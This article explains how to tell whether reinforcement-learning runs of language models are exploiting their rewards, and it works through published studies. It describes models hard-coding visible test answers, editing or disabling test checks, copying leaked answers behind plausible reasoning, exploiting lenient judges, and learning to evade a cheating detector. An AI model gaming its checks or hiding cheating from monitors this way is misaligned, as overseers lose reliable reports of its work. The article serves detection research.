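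The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier rejects. From that checkpoint they started five reinforcement-learning runs with different seeds, using GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those that beat the group's average reward more likely. On test prompts, the average share of accepted responses rose from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the share of correct ones fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. Both changes occurred in all five runs. The final acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, less than one response in a test of 128.

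All five runs used the exploit, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 100 percent for the exploit rate. That rate applies only to runs from this checkpoint, which already gave wrong but accepted answers 39 percent of the time. The runs therefore amplified an exploit the model had already learned, and we don't know how many would have found it on their own.

The starting mixture can determine which way training goes. Moya and colleagues also simulated simpler policies that choose from a fixed list of responses. When wrong answers made up half of the accepted responses at the start, correctness fell throughout training. When they made up 30 percent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 10 percent it rose along with the reward. Runs that start from the same checkpoint share its mixture, so they may well all end up with the same strategy.

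A reference score would expose the circling boats, because an analyst who knows that finishers score about 1,000 would question ten scores near 1,200. It wouldn't help with the digit task, where a model that solved every problem honestly would also have an acceptance rate near 100 percent.

Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit, which applies even to a monitor that sees everything training produces, including the prompts, responses, verifier decisions, network weights and gradients. Two cases can have the same verifier even though every accepted response is correct in one and some accepted responses are wrong in the other. Training depends only on the verifier's decisions, so it produces the same records with the same probabilities in both cases. Any monitor would therefore raise an alarm equally often in each, and extra runs wouldn't change that.

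The proof assumes that the monitor has no information about correctness beyond the verifier's decisions. A person who understands the digit task can read a response and see that it is wrong. Inspecting responses can therefore reveal an exploit that no statistic on the returns can detect.

### Different exploits, similar returns

A reward can have several flaws, and different runs may exploit different ones. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied this in mathematics training where a second language model judges each answer against the reference solution. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. They followed 14 such patterns through 36 main runs with seven judges. Each run had 300 training steps of 256 responses each.

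Before training, the researchers calculated each pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded responses per step that it should produce at the start:

$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times q \times a$$

Here $q$ is the share of the starting model's responses that follow the pattern, and $a$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. A pattern with $q = 2.13\%$ and $a = 61\%$ has an exposure of 3.3. One with $q = 0.59\%$ and $a = 90\%$ has an exposure of 1.4, although the judge accepts it on more problems.

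The original model almost never produced these patterns, so the researchers mixed all 14 into a preliminary round of fine-tuning, each at 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, except in three control runs. They counted a pattern as exploited once its accepted wrong answers, as a share of all outputs, had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs and was the most frequent pattern in only two. The 12 runs came from three starting checkpoints, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent successes.

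Runs with different seeds exploited different patterns first under the same judge. But in these main runs, the seed also determined how much of each pattern went into the fine-tuning, so chance alone did not cause the variation. Six additional runs allow a cleaner comparison because they used three recipes with two seeds each, and both runs of a recipe had the same two patterns in the same proportions. In the table, an "authority claim" is a statement that the answer is correct because of the writer's advanced methods, and a "proof claim" is a statement, made without a proof, that the answer can be proven.

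| Recipe and seed | First pattern exploited | Pattern that later replaced it | Judge's acceptance rate for the last pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, seed 0 | Authority claim, step 60 | None | 61% |
| A, seed 1 | Authority claim, step 50 | Proof claim | 90% |
| B, seed 0 | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:" | 86% |
| B, seed 1 | "{", step 40 | "Thought process:" | 86% |
| C, seed 0 | Proof claim, step 60 | None | 90% |
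| C, seed 1 | Proof claim, step 50 | None | 90% |

Exposure predicted the first pattern in all six runs, and changing the seed never affected that pattern. But the two runs of recipe A ended with different exploits.

The replacements happen because GRPO compares each response with its group's average. Early in training the judge rejects most responses to hard problems, so a pattern that it often accepts beats the average. Once one pattern fills most of each group, the average approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In every run where a second pattern emerged, the judge accepted it more often than the first. With recipe A and seed 0, the higher-reward proof claims had disappeared from the model's outputs, so training could not reinforce them.

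The appendix gives no final returns for these runs, but the acceptance rates allow an estimate. If all of a run's outputs follow one pattern, its return should be close to the judge's acceptance rate for that pattern. The two recipe A runs would then score about 61 and 90 percent. With 200 evaluation outputs, the standard errors are about 3 and 2 percentage points, so one could distinguish these runs by their returns alone.

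That doesn't work for every pair of exploits. Another judge, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, accepts "{" on 63 percent of problems and "Thought process:" on 61 percent. An analyst would need about 4,700 outputs from each run for the 2-point gap to reach two standard errors, and ordinary variation between runs could still hide it. Training also does little to push such runs toward the same exploit, because neither pattern has much advantage over the other.

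Returns are more useful here for separating exploiting runs from the rest. In the six additional runs, the judges accepted only 21 to 22 percent of the starting model's outputs, far below what any of the final exploits would earn. An analyst might therefore find a clear upper group, inspect one run from it, and repair only the flaw that run used. In four repeated runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern by rule, and the model exploited another every time. Blocking the pattern that originally came first delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another.

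### Honest and exploiting runs at the same ceiling

When a reward has a maximum, honest and exploiting runs can both reach it. In the digit task, for example, Moya and colleagues trained five more runs from the same checkpoint with a correction that used audits, which are labels showing whether an accepted response is really correct.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% |
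| Verifier reward with audits | 98.9% | 97.2% |

The acceptance rates of all ten runs would form a single group just below 100 percent, although half the runs nearly always answer correctly and the other half almost never do. So if a change of seed produced both kinds of run, the returns couldn't separate them. These runs don't show that it would, because the two sets differ in their training method.

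Below the ceiling, an exploit may simply pay no better than honest work. Training then has less reason to adopt it. In GRPO, if the verifier or judge accepts a share $q$ of the responses in a group of eight, each accepted response counts in the update with a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

In the judge study, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of early responses to hard problems and nearly two thirds of those to easy ones. The formula gives weights of roughly 1.9 for the hard problems and 0.7 for the easy ones. None of the 12 runs on easy problems developed an exploit, though some patterns had exposures of up to 9.4. In the main runs, the lowest exposure at which a pattern took hold was 1.9. The easy and hard problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

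An exploit can spread even when it earns the same reward as the intended solution. In the digit task, copying a hint earned as much as answering correctly, yet accepted wrong answers grew from 39 to 97 percent of responses. They already made up more than half of the accepted responses at the start, so they contributed heavily to each update. Moya and colleagues call this effect hack bias. It strengthens as the exploit becomes more common, unless training also favours correct answers enough to offset it.

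### Equal scores from different rules

Well before these studies, researchers observed runs that scored nearly the same but behaved differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

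The researchers then used a diagnostic set designed to expose shortcuts, such as answering "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence appears in the first. That shortcut gives the wrong answer for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The runs' accuracy on such swapped sentences ranged from 0 to 66 percent. Comparing their individual answers on the ordinary test set would not have revealed much either, because two runs agreed on 93 percent of answers on average.

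Later work found a matching division in the networks' weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 result by Juneja and colleagues, in which the models that relied on the shortcut and those that used sentence structure lay in separate low-error regions of weight space. In the 2026 experiments by Zhao and colleagues, models following either of the two grammar rules also had nearly equal scores.

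Agents that play together can reach the same score with incompatible habits. Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that learn that the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card". This works well between copies of the same agent but confuses anyone else.

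*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) showed that one return level can hide several strategies by pairing agents from separate training runs, a test known as cross-play. Agents trained with the SAD method played well with themselves but failed with every other SAD agent. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) tested ten runs of the Other-Play method in the three-player game. The agents averaged 23.98 points with copies of themselves and 17.36 with agents from other runs. The paper's new training method narrowed this gap considerably. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines whether such methods withstand changes in implementation details as well as changes of seed.

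Agents trained on the same rewards can also learn different goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents played CoinRun, a game whose only reward is for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so running to the right earned the full reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in some training levels made this less common.

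Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified maze in which both colour and shape identified the goal. They then separated the two features and gave the agents a choice. The agents had learned to detect the goal through one particular colour channel. Retraining with a different seed could change which objects they preferred, and nothing in the training task favoured one preference over another.

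Most of these cases are not exploits as defined here, because the runs did the intended task under training conditions. A CoinRun agent that always runs right does collect the coin when the coin is at the end of the level. The returns don't reveal the difference in strategy, which matters only when conditions change. To find the difference, the analyst needs a test in which the strategies lead to different results, such as moving the coin or pairing the agent with an unfamiliar partner.

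### Training that ends before any run finds the exploit

A single group of returns may also mean that no run has found the exploit yet. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small grid game in which an agent has to put a ball in a box while a camera watches. The agent can block the camera and then score twice. In the original experiments, with about a million training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5 percent. MONA, a safer method, limits how far ahead the agent plans and rewards it with an overseer's approval. With a perfect overseer, MONA ended with no hacking, and the agent did the intended task 99.9 percent of the time.

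Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one and trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps. The best run, at 1,536 steps (about 1/650 of the original training), never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that most of the results come from a single seed. A useful comparison would be to train with ordinary reinforcement learning for the same 1,536 steps. If that produced no hacking either, the absence of hacking would not be evidence that the learned overseer helped.

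The judge study gives a rough estimate of how long training must last for an exploit to appear. The first exploit appeared at about step 280 divided by its exposure, usually within a factor of two. An exploit with an exposure of 4 should therefore appear around step 70, and one with an exposure of 2 around step 140. A run stopped at step 100 would probably show the exploit with an exposure of 4 but not the one with an exposure of 2.

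In the three control runs without added patterns, no exploit appeared within 300 steps. When the researchers sampled the original model, only 19 of 174,760 responses followed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all such responses, that would be about 0.03 rewarded responses per step. Patterns in the main runs needed at least 234 rewarded responses before they counted as exploited. At a constant rate, reaching 234 would take about 8,400 steps, 28 times the length of the run. Reinforcement could shorten that time, but the patterns could also disappear from the outputs first. The control runs therefore provide little evidence about what would happen in much longer training.

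A planted loophole can show whether training is long enough to find an easy exploit. Lyu and colleagues built a judge that accepted every answer not written in the required box, and the model exploited it from step 150. If no run finds such a loophole, the absence of other exploits is not reassuring. Finding the planted loophole doesn't show that training is long enough to find a rarer one.

### What a single peak rules out

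With enough runs, a single peak is evidence against one specific situation, where many runs use each of two strategies and the strategies earn clearly different returns. Suppose a dip test on the final returns of 170 runs is not significant. If between 10 and 90 percent of runs had used the exploit, and the two groups' returns were tightly clustered and far apart, the test would have had at least an 80 percent chance of rejecting a single peak.

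The range of detectable exploit rates is symmetric around 50 percent because the dip depends on the size of the smaller group, so a rate of 95 percent is as hard to detect as one of 5 percent. The range shrinks if the groups' returns overlap and disappears if the strategies earn the same return.

Inspecting a few randomly chosen runs can catch much of what the test misses. If every run uses the exploit, inspecting one is enough to find it. If half of them do, five randomly chosen runs will include at least one that uses it 97 percent of the time, even if all the returns are equal. Choosing only the highest-scoring runs has no advantage when returns don't depend on the strategy. A rare exploit with ordinary returns remains the hardest case, because a small random sample will probably not include it.

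## Checking what each group of runs does: twenty coding runs worked through

One published experiment gives two scores for each of twenty runs, so we can follow the whole analysis from the scores to the behaviour. The first score is close to what training rewarded, and the second played no part in training.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HackTrace*, trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on 574 short Python problems. Each prompt contained one test, and the other tests were hidden. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the visible test, minus 0.003 for every 100 characters of code. It could therefore earn the reward without solving the problem, for example by returning the expected answer for the one input shown. Ten runs trained on this reward, and ten more on the same reward with an added penalty for suspected cheating. After 120 training steps, the researchers evaluated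 every run on the same 60 new problems.

The visible pass rate is the share of those 60 problems on which a run's program passes the visible test. It differs slightly from the final return because it leaves out the deduction for length. A program of 500 characters loses only 0.015, so the difference hardly matters for the first ten runs.

### Ten runs judged by their scores alone

The first ten runs have these visible pass rates, from lowest to highest:

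0, 0, 0.083, 0.900, 0.933, 0.967, 0.983, 0.983, 1, 1

Three runs lie at the bottom, seven lie at the top, and there is nothing in between. The best-fitting one-peaked curve peaks in the larger, upper group and gets steeper on the way there. If the dip is $D$, the curve can be at most $D$ just below 0, must be at least $0.3-D$ at 0.083, and can be at most $0.3+D$ just below 0.900. Its slope across the gap must be at least as large as its slope before the gap:

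$$\frac{(0.3-D)-D}{0.083} \le \frac{(0.3+D)-(0.3-D)}{0.900-0.083}$$

The smallest $D$ that satisfies this is 0.136. With ten runs, the dip can range from 0.05 to 0.25. Mächler gives the maximum in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*. The 5 percent limit for ten runs is roughly 0.14, so the test narrowly fails to reject a single peak. This result depends on the run at 0.083, which passed the visible test on five problems. If it had passed on none, the dip would have been 0.150 and the test would have rejected a single peak.

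A mixture model gives a much clearer answer. With a shared standard deviation, the fitted groups have means of 0.028 and 0.967 and a standard deviation of 0.036, and the upper group contains 70 percent of the runs. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 37.5, well above the 4.6 needed to prefer two components under BIC. On the scale many programs use, where BIC contains twice the log-likelihood, the two-component model is better by about 33 points. The evidence is this strong partly because the model assumes each group is normal, which cannot be exactly true of rates between 0 and 1.

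An analyst could reasonably conclude that there are two groups. But seven runs that learned to program and three that failed would give the same scores, so the analyst has no evidence of cheating.

### What the hidden tests add

Each of the seven high-scoring runs passed all the tests on only one of the 60 problems (1.7 percent), and the three low-scoring runs did so on none. Each high-scoring run passed the visible test on 54 to 60 problems, so at least 53 of its programs earned the reward but failed on another input.

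Jiang and colleagues used these two rates to label each run. A run is "collapsed" if it passes the visible test on fewer than 5 percent of problems. Otherwise, it is "hacking" if its visible pass rate exceeds its pass rate for all tests by more than 0.3, and "alive and honest" if not. They added the "collapsed" label because a run that solves nothing has no gap between the two rates and would otherwise count as honest. Among the first ten runs, seven are hacking, two have collapsed and one is alive and honest.

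The last label is misleading here. The run passed the visible test on five problems and all the tests on none, so every program that earned it a reward was wrong. Its gap is only 0.083 because it earned so little. Jiang and colleagues state that the labels don't establish honesty in the ordinary sense. No run in this set solved more than one problem, so the two groups in the returns separate runs that often earned the reward from runs that rarely or never did, rather than exploiting runs from honest ones.

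### The same training with a penalty

In the other ten runs, a detector scored each response for cheating. After the model had written a program, the researchers appended a question asking whether it had responded truthfully and the fixed answer "Yes". The detector, a simple classifier, then used the network's internal state to estimate the probability of cheating. Training subtracted ten times this probability from the reward. In tests on labelled responses, the detector ranked a cheating response above an honest one about 98 percent of the time.

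A probability of 0.1 therefore subtracts a full point, as much as passing the visible test adds. The table shows the visible pass rate, although it is no longer a close substitute for the return in these runs. The counts below are out of 60 problems.

| Passed visible test | Passed all tests | Gap | Visible passes that failed another test | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | Collapsed |
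| 25 | 14 | 0.183 | 44% | Alive and honest |
| 27 | 21 | 0.100 | 22% | Alive and honest |
| 28 | 22 | 0.100 | 21% | Alive and honest |
| 28 | 23 | 0.083 | 18% | Alive and honest |
| 31 | 16 | 0.250 | 48% | Alive and honest |
| 33 | 23 | 0.167 | 30% | Alive and honest |
| 33 | 27 | 0.100 | 18% | Alive and honest |
| 41 | 21 | 0.333 | 49% | Hacking |
| 55 | 4 | 0.850 | 93% | Hacking |

Seven runs have visible pass rates between 0.417 and 0.550. The two hacking runs are at 0.683 and 0.917, and the collapsed run is at 0.

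None of the methods based on returns detects the two hacking runs. The dip is 0.100, far from significant, and comes entirely from tied scores, since two runs share a rate of 0.467 and two share 0.550.

The mixture model picks out the wrong run. With a shared standard deviation, its best second component contains only the collapsed run, and the likelihood-ratio statistic of 2.4 is below the required 4.6. With separate standard deviations, and excluding fits that collapse onto tied scores, the statistic is 7.1, just above the 6.9 needed for BIC to favor two components. But one component is a narrow group around 0.49, and the other is a very wide one that covers the scores at 0, 0.683 and 0.917, which puts a run that scored 0 in the same group as the most successful exploiter.

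Grubbs' outlier test also fails to flag the run at 0.917 because of the collapsed run. Its $G$ is 1.81, below the limit of 2.18 for a high outlier among ten values. Without the collapsed run, $G$ rises to 2.30 and exceeds the limit of 2.11 for nine values. An analyst has good reason to exclude a collapsed run when looking for high scores, but should plan this before seeing how it changes the result.

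The run at 0.683 is labelled as hacking only because of where the threshold lies. Its gap of 0.333 corresponds to 20 problems, and the threshold of 0.3 to 18. If the programs for two of those 20 problems had passed the remaining tests, the run would have been labelled "alive and honest". With 60 problems, the gap has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a different set of problems could easily change the label.

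This run also passed all the tests on 21 problems, the average for the seven runs labelled as honest. Of its programs that passed the visible test, 49 percent failed another test, compared with 48 percent for the run that passed the visible test on 31 problems. The two runs have opposite labels despite these similar rates, because one earned more rewards in total. We would have to read the programs to know whether either run involved cheating.

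### Choosing a held-out measure

Before looking at individual responses, the analyst should score every run on a held-out measure, which is a measure of the intended task that training did not reward. Computing it takes little work once the policies are saved, and for the first ten runs it was enough to answer the main question. The analyst should report the gap between the training reward and the held-out score both directly and as a share of the rewarded responses, because a run that earns little reward always has a small gap.

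Honest code has bugs too, so a program can fail a hidden test without exploiting the reward. In a separate experiment by Jiang and colleagues, with a larger model and harder problems, a language model judged whether the programs that passed the visible tests were honest. Under strong penalties, a third or more of those it judged honest failed the hidden tests. Ordinary mistakes could therefore account for most of the failures in the runs above that had a failure rate of 48 or 49 percent, but a rate of 93 percent is hard to explain that way.

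Passing the hidden tests doesn't prove that a program is a genuine solution either. In the same paper's large collection of coding attempts, 150 programs classified as shortcuts passed the hidden tests. A weak hidden test can accept a program that handles only a few special cases.

A held-out measure is most convincing if it can be computed exactly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that checks the answer. The reward depends on the edited files, but the held-out measure compares the answer with the original numbers and target. A response counts as a hack if it earns the reward and fails that comparison. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion.

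The measure must also not be used in training. In the penalised coding runs, the detector's score was part of the reward, so a low score at the end could mean the model stopped cheating or that it learned to cheat in ways the detector misses. Jiang and colleagues observed such evasion with a detector based on word counts. After longer training against it, 339 of the 344 shortcuts in successful responses scored below 0.5. Most of the shortcuts no longer contained comments, whose wording the detector had used to identify them.

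### Reading responses from every group

The analyst should next read responses from every group of runs, including the lowest. In the coding experiment, the table doesn't show whether the two runs at zero wrote wrong programs, empty answers or code that the grader couldn't run. In another experiment, which trained ten runs against a cheating detector, Jiang and colleagues recorded how often the final program file was empty. The average share of empty files rose from 41 percent at step 120 to 90 percent at step 360. By then no run passed a test by cheating, so an analyst who looked only at cheating would have called the result a success.

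Within a run, it is more efficient to read responses that earned the reward. In the run at 0.683, 20 of the 60 programs passed the visible test but failed another. A random sample of five programs would miss all 20 of them 12 percent of the time if drawn from all 60, but only 3 percent of the time if drawn from the 41 that passed the visible test. A few failures are still worth reading, because an unsuccessful attempt to cheat shows what the policy has learned. For example, a program that tries to hard-code the expected answer but contains a typo earns no reward and does not affect the gap.

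Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can make an exploit look like honest work. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) put the correct answer to each maths problem in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number, and the model learned to copy it. In one example, the reasoning contains a plausible calculation and an apparent self-correction, and ends with the hinted answer. In another set-up, the grader accepted any negative number, so the model reasoned normally and then put a minus sign before its result.

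Wang and colleagues measured how well a second language model, the monitor, could detect such cheating from the written reasoning. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if the monitor flags every cheating response and no others. For a model trained with leaked answers, the monitor scored about 0.7 on maths and less than 0.1 on code. The analyst should therefore check whether the answer is right and not rely on the written reasoning.

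Wang and colleagues' own method cuts the reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer immediately. If the model can earn the reward after a small part of its reasoning, it probably didn't need the rest to find the answer. They compare the result with the same measurement on the model before reinforcement learning. On the same test, the method scored nearly 1.0 on maths and about 0.6 on code. It doesn't work if the model has stopped writing reasoning, as the smallest model did in one coding set-up.

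### Scoring saved policies with the flaw removed

When reading suggests a particular flaw, the analyst can remove it and score the saved policies again. If the flaw is in the grader, the analyst can grade the same responses with a corrected version. Wang and colleagues did this for the grader that accepted negative numbers, and classified a response as hacking if it passed the flawed version and failed the corrected one. In the coding experiment, running all the tests on the saved programs has the same effect.

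If the flaw is in the task, the policy has to respond again to a changed version. For leaked answers, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. This is a stricter check than removing the hint, because a model that copies hints will give the wrong answer it was shown. The coding runs could be checked in a similar way by showing one of the other tests in the prompt. If the policy hard-codes its answers, it would write a different program to match the new test, whereas a program that solves the problem would pass either test.

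The repaired version should differ from the original in only one respect, since small changes to a prompt can alter behaviour for other reasons. In one group of coding attempts, Jiang and colleagues used a prompt that explicitly allowed the model to recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs. The model took shortcuts in about 22 percent of attempts on the test problems, but in only 0.9 percent after they removed this permission. Removing the phrase "by any means necessary" made little difference when the model could edit the test file. The rate was 16.3 percent with the phrase and 19.5 percent without it.

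A fall in the score after the repair shows that the policy depended on whatever the analyst changed. The policy may still be able to solve the task honestly, since learning to copy answers doesn't necessarily remove the ability to calculate them. If the score doesn't fall, the analyst can rule out only the suspected flaw. The policy may be exploiting a different one, as happened in the judge study when the researchers added a rule to block one pattern.

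### Describing behaviour by features

Reading a few responses works for ten runs but is slow for hundreds. The analyst can instead compute simple features of every response and average them over each run. For the coding runs, useful features would be the share of empty answers, the share of programs that hard-code the visible test's expected output, program length and the number of branches. A clustering algorithm then groups runs with similar averages. The return should not be one of the features, because the analyst wants to know whether groups based on behaviour match the groups in the returns.

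Khalifa and colleagues used features like these to describe two models that hacked the number task in different ways. They recorded whether a response modified the test file, removed the check, changed the target or changed the given numbers. The figures below are for responses generated without random sampling. The last two columns are shares of the hacking responses.

| Model | Hacking responses | Modified the test file | Changed the target |
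|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.7% | 0% | 100% |

The larger model disabled the check, while the smaller one changed the target to a number it could reach. An analyst who recorded only changes to the test file would therefore have found no hacking in the smaller model. The models differed in training as well as size, since only the larger one had first learned from example solutions, about 1.2 percent of which cheated. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a different seed alone can change which exploit a model finds.

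Jiang and colleagues' results show the same weakness. They combined seven features of the program the model wrote, including how many of the visible tests' expected outputs are hard-coded in it. Where the model couldn't edit the tests, these features ranked a successful shortcut above an honest solution to the same problem 98 percent of the time. Where it could edit them, the figure for all attempts was 61 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Features that describe edits to the tests showed the opposite pattern, scoring 99 percent where edits were possible and exactly 50 percent where they weren't.

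Features therefore work best for kinds of cheating the analyst already has in mind. To look for unknown kinds, Wang and colleagues grouped responses by how early the reasoning was enough to earn the reward, then compared the text in each group. This identified the loopholes they had planted. But a clustering algorithm returns as many groups as the analyst asks for, and two groups may differ only in coding style, so the analyst should read some responses from each group before naming it.

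### Labelling without seeing the score

Labelers may read an odd program as a trick if they know its run scored 1.0, but as a mistake if they know the run scored 0.5. They should therefore not know which run a response came from, or that run's return or group. A practical way to do this is to take perhaps 20 rewarded responses from each run, give them new names, shuffle them together, and have two people label them separately using written definitions. For runs that earned no reward, the sample should be of failed responses instead.

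The definitions matter because people can agree that a program is a shortcut but disagree about what kind. To check the labels in the main *HackTrace* collection, a person who was not an author labelled 305 attempts without seeing the labels from the language-model judge. The person's labels matched the judge's on whether an attempt was a shortcut in 97.0 percent of cases, but on the exact category in only 78.5 percent. Cohen's kappa for the shortcut labels, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.94. Five of the nine disagreements about shortcuts concerned edits to the test file that the person did not count as cheating.

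That audit was blind to the judge's labels, but the judge was not blind to the scores, because its input included the visible and hidden test results. This is reasonable when building a training set for a detector, but it is a problem when checking whether the labels match the groups in the returns, because the scores can influence both the labels and the groups.

An automatic rule doesn't depend on which group a run belongs to, but it can still misclassify programs. In their larger reinforcement-learning experiment, Jiang and colleagues used a rule that flagged a program if it failed on hidden inputs and its outputs were empty, constant or copied from the visible tests. The judge confirmed only 82 of 119 flagged programs. The others were genuine attempts that crashed, ran out of time or printed a constant because of a bug.

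Before labelling starts, the analyst also needs to choose a rule for turning response labels into one label per run. One possible rule is to label a run as an exploit run if more than half of its rewarded responses are exploits. If every failure on a hidden test counts as an exploit, the penalised run at 0.683 does not get this label, with 49 percent, but the run at 0.083 in the first set does, with 100 percent.

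### Comparing the groups with the labels

With a group and a label for each run, the analyst can put the counts in a two-by-two table. For the first ten coding runs, using Jiang and colleagues' labels, it looks like this:

| | Labelled as hacking | Not labelled as hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Upper group | 7 | 0 |
| Lower group | 0 | 3 |

Fisher's exact test asks how often such a strong match would occur if the labels had nothing to do with the groups. There are 120 ways to choose which three of the ten runs are not labelled as hacking, and only one of them places all three in the lower group:

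$$p = \frac{1}{120} \approx 0.008$$

This p-value is calculated correctly, but it is poor evidence because the label depends on the score. A run can only have a gap above 0.3 if its visible pass rate is above 0.3, so no run in the lower group could have been labelled as hacking, whatever it did.

The result changes if low-scoring runs can also receive the label. Suppose a run gets the label when most of its rewarded programs fail the hidden tests. All seven runs in the upper group get it, and so does the run at 0.083. The two runs at zero have no rewarded programs to judge. All eight runs that earned any reward therefore have the same label, so it has no relation to the groups. Fisher's test is informative only if the labels come from behaviour and a run in either group could have received either label.

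The test can also compare the two sets of runs. The penalty reduced the number of hacking runs from seven of ten to two of ten (two-sided p = 0.07). If the run at 0.683 counted as honest, the second count would be one of ten, and p would be 0.02. Whether the reduction is significant at the 5 percent level therefore depends on two problems out of 60, so a report should give both results.

The held-out measure shows the effect of the penalty without a threshold. The average share of problems on which a program passed all the tests was 1.2 percent in the first set and 28.5 percent in the second. Both averages include the collapsed runs and the hacking runs.

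### An interval for the exploit rate

Seven exploiting runs out of ten give an estimated exploit rate of 70 percent, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 93 percent. If the run at 0.083 also counts as an exploiter, the estimate rises to 80 percent and the interval runs from 44 to 97 percent.

The collapsed runs belong in the total, just as crashed runs do, because some fresh runs will collapse too. An analyst may also want the rate among runs that earn any reward. If the run at 0.083 counts as honest, that rate is seven of eight, with an interval from 47 to nearly 100 percent. If someone made the training more stable, so that no run collapsed, the rate among all runs could rise even though the reward had not become easier to exploit.

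For the penalised runs, two of ten gives an interval from 3 to 56 percent, and one of ten gives 0.3 to 45 percent.
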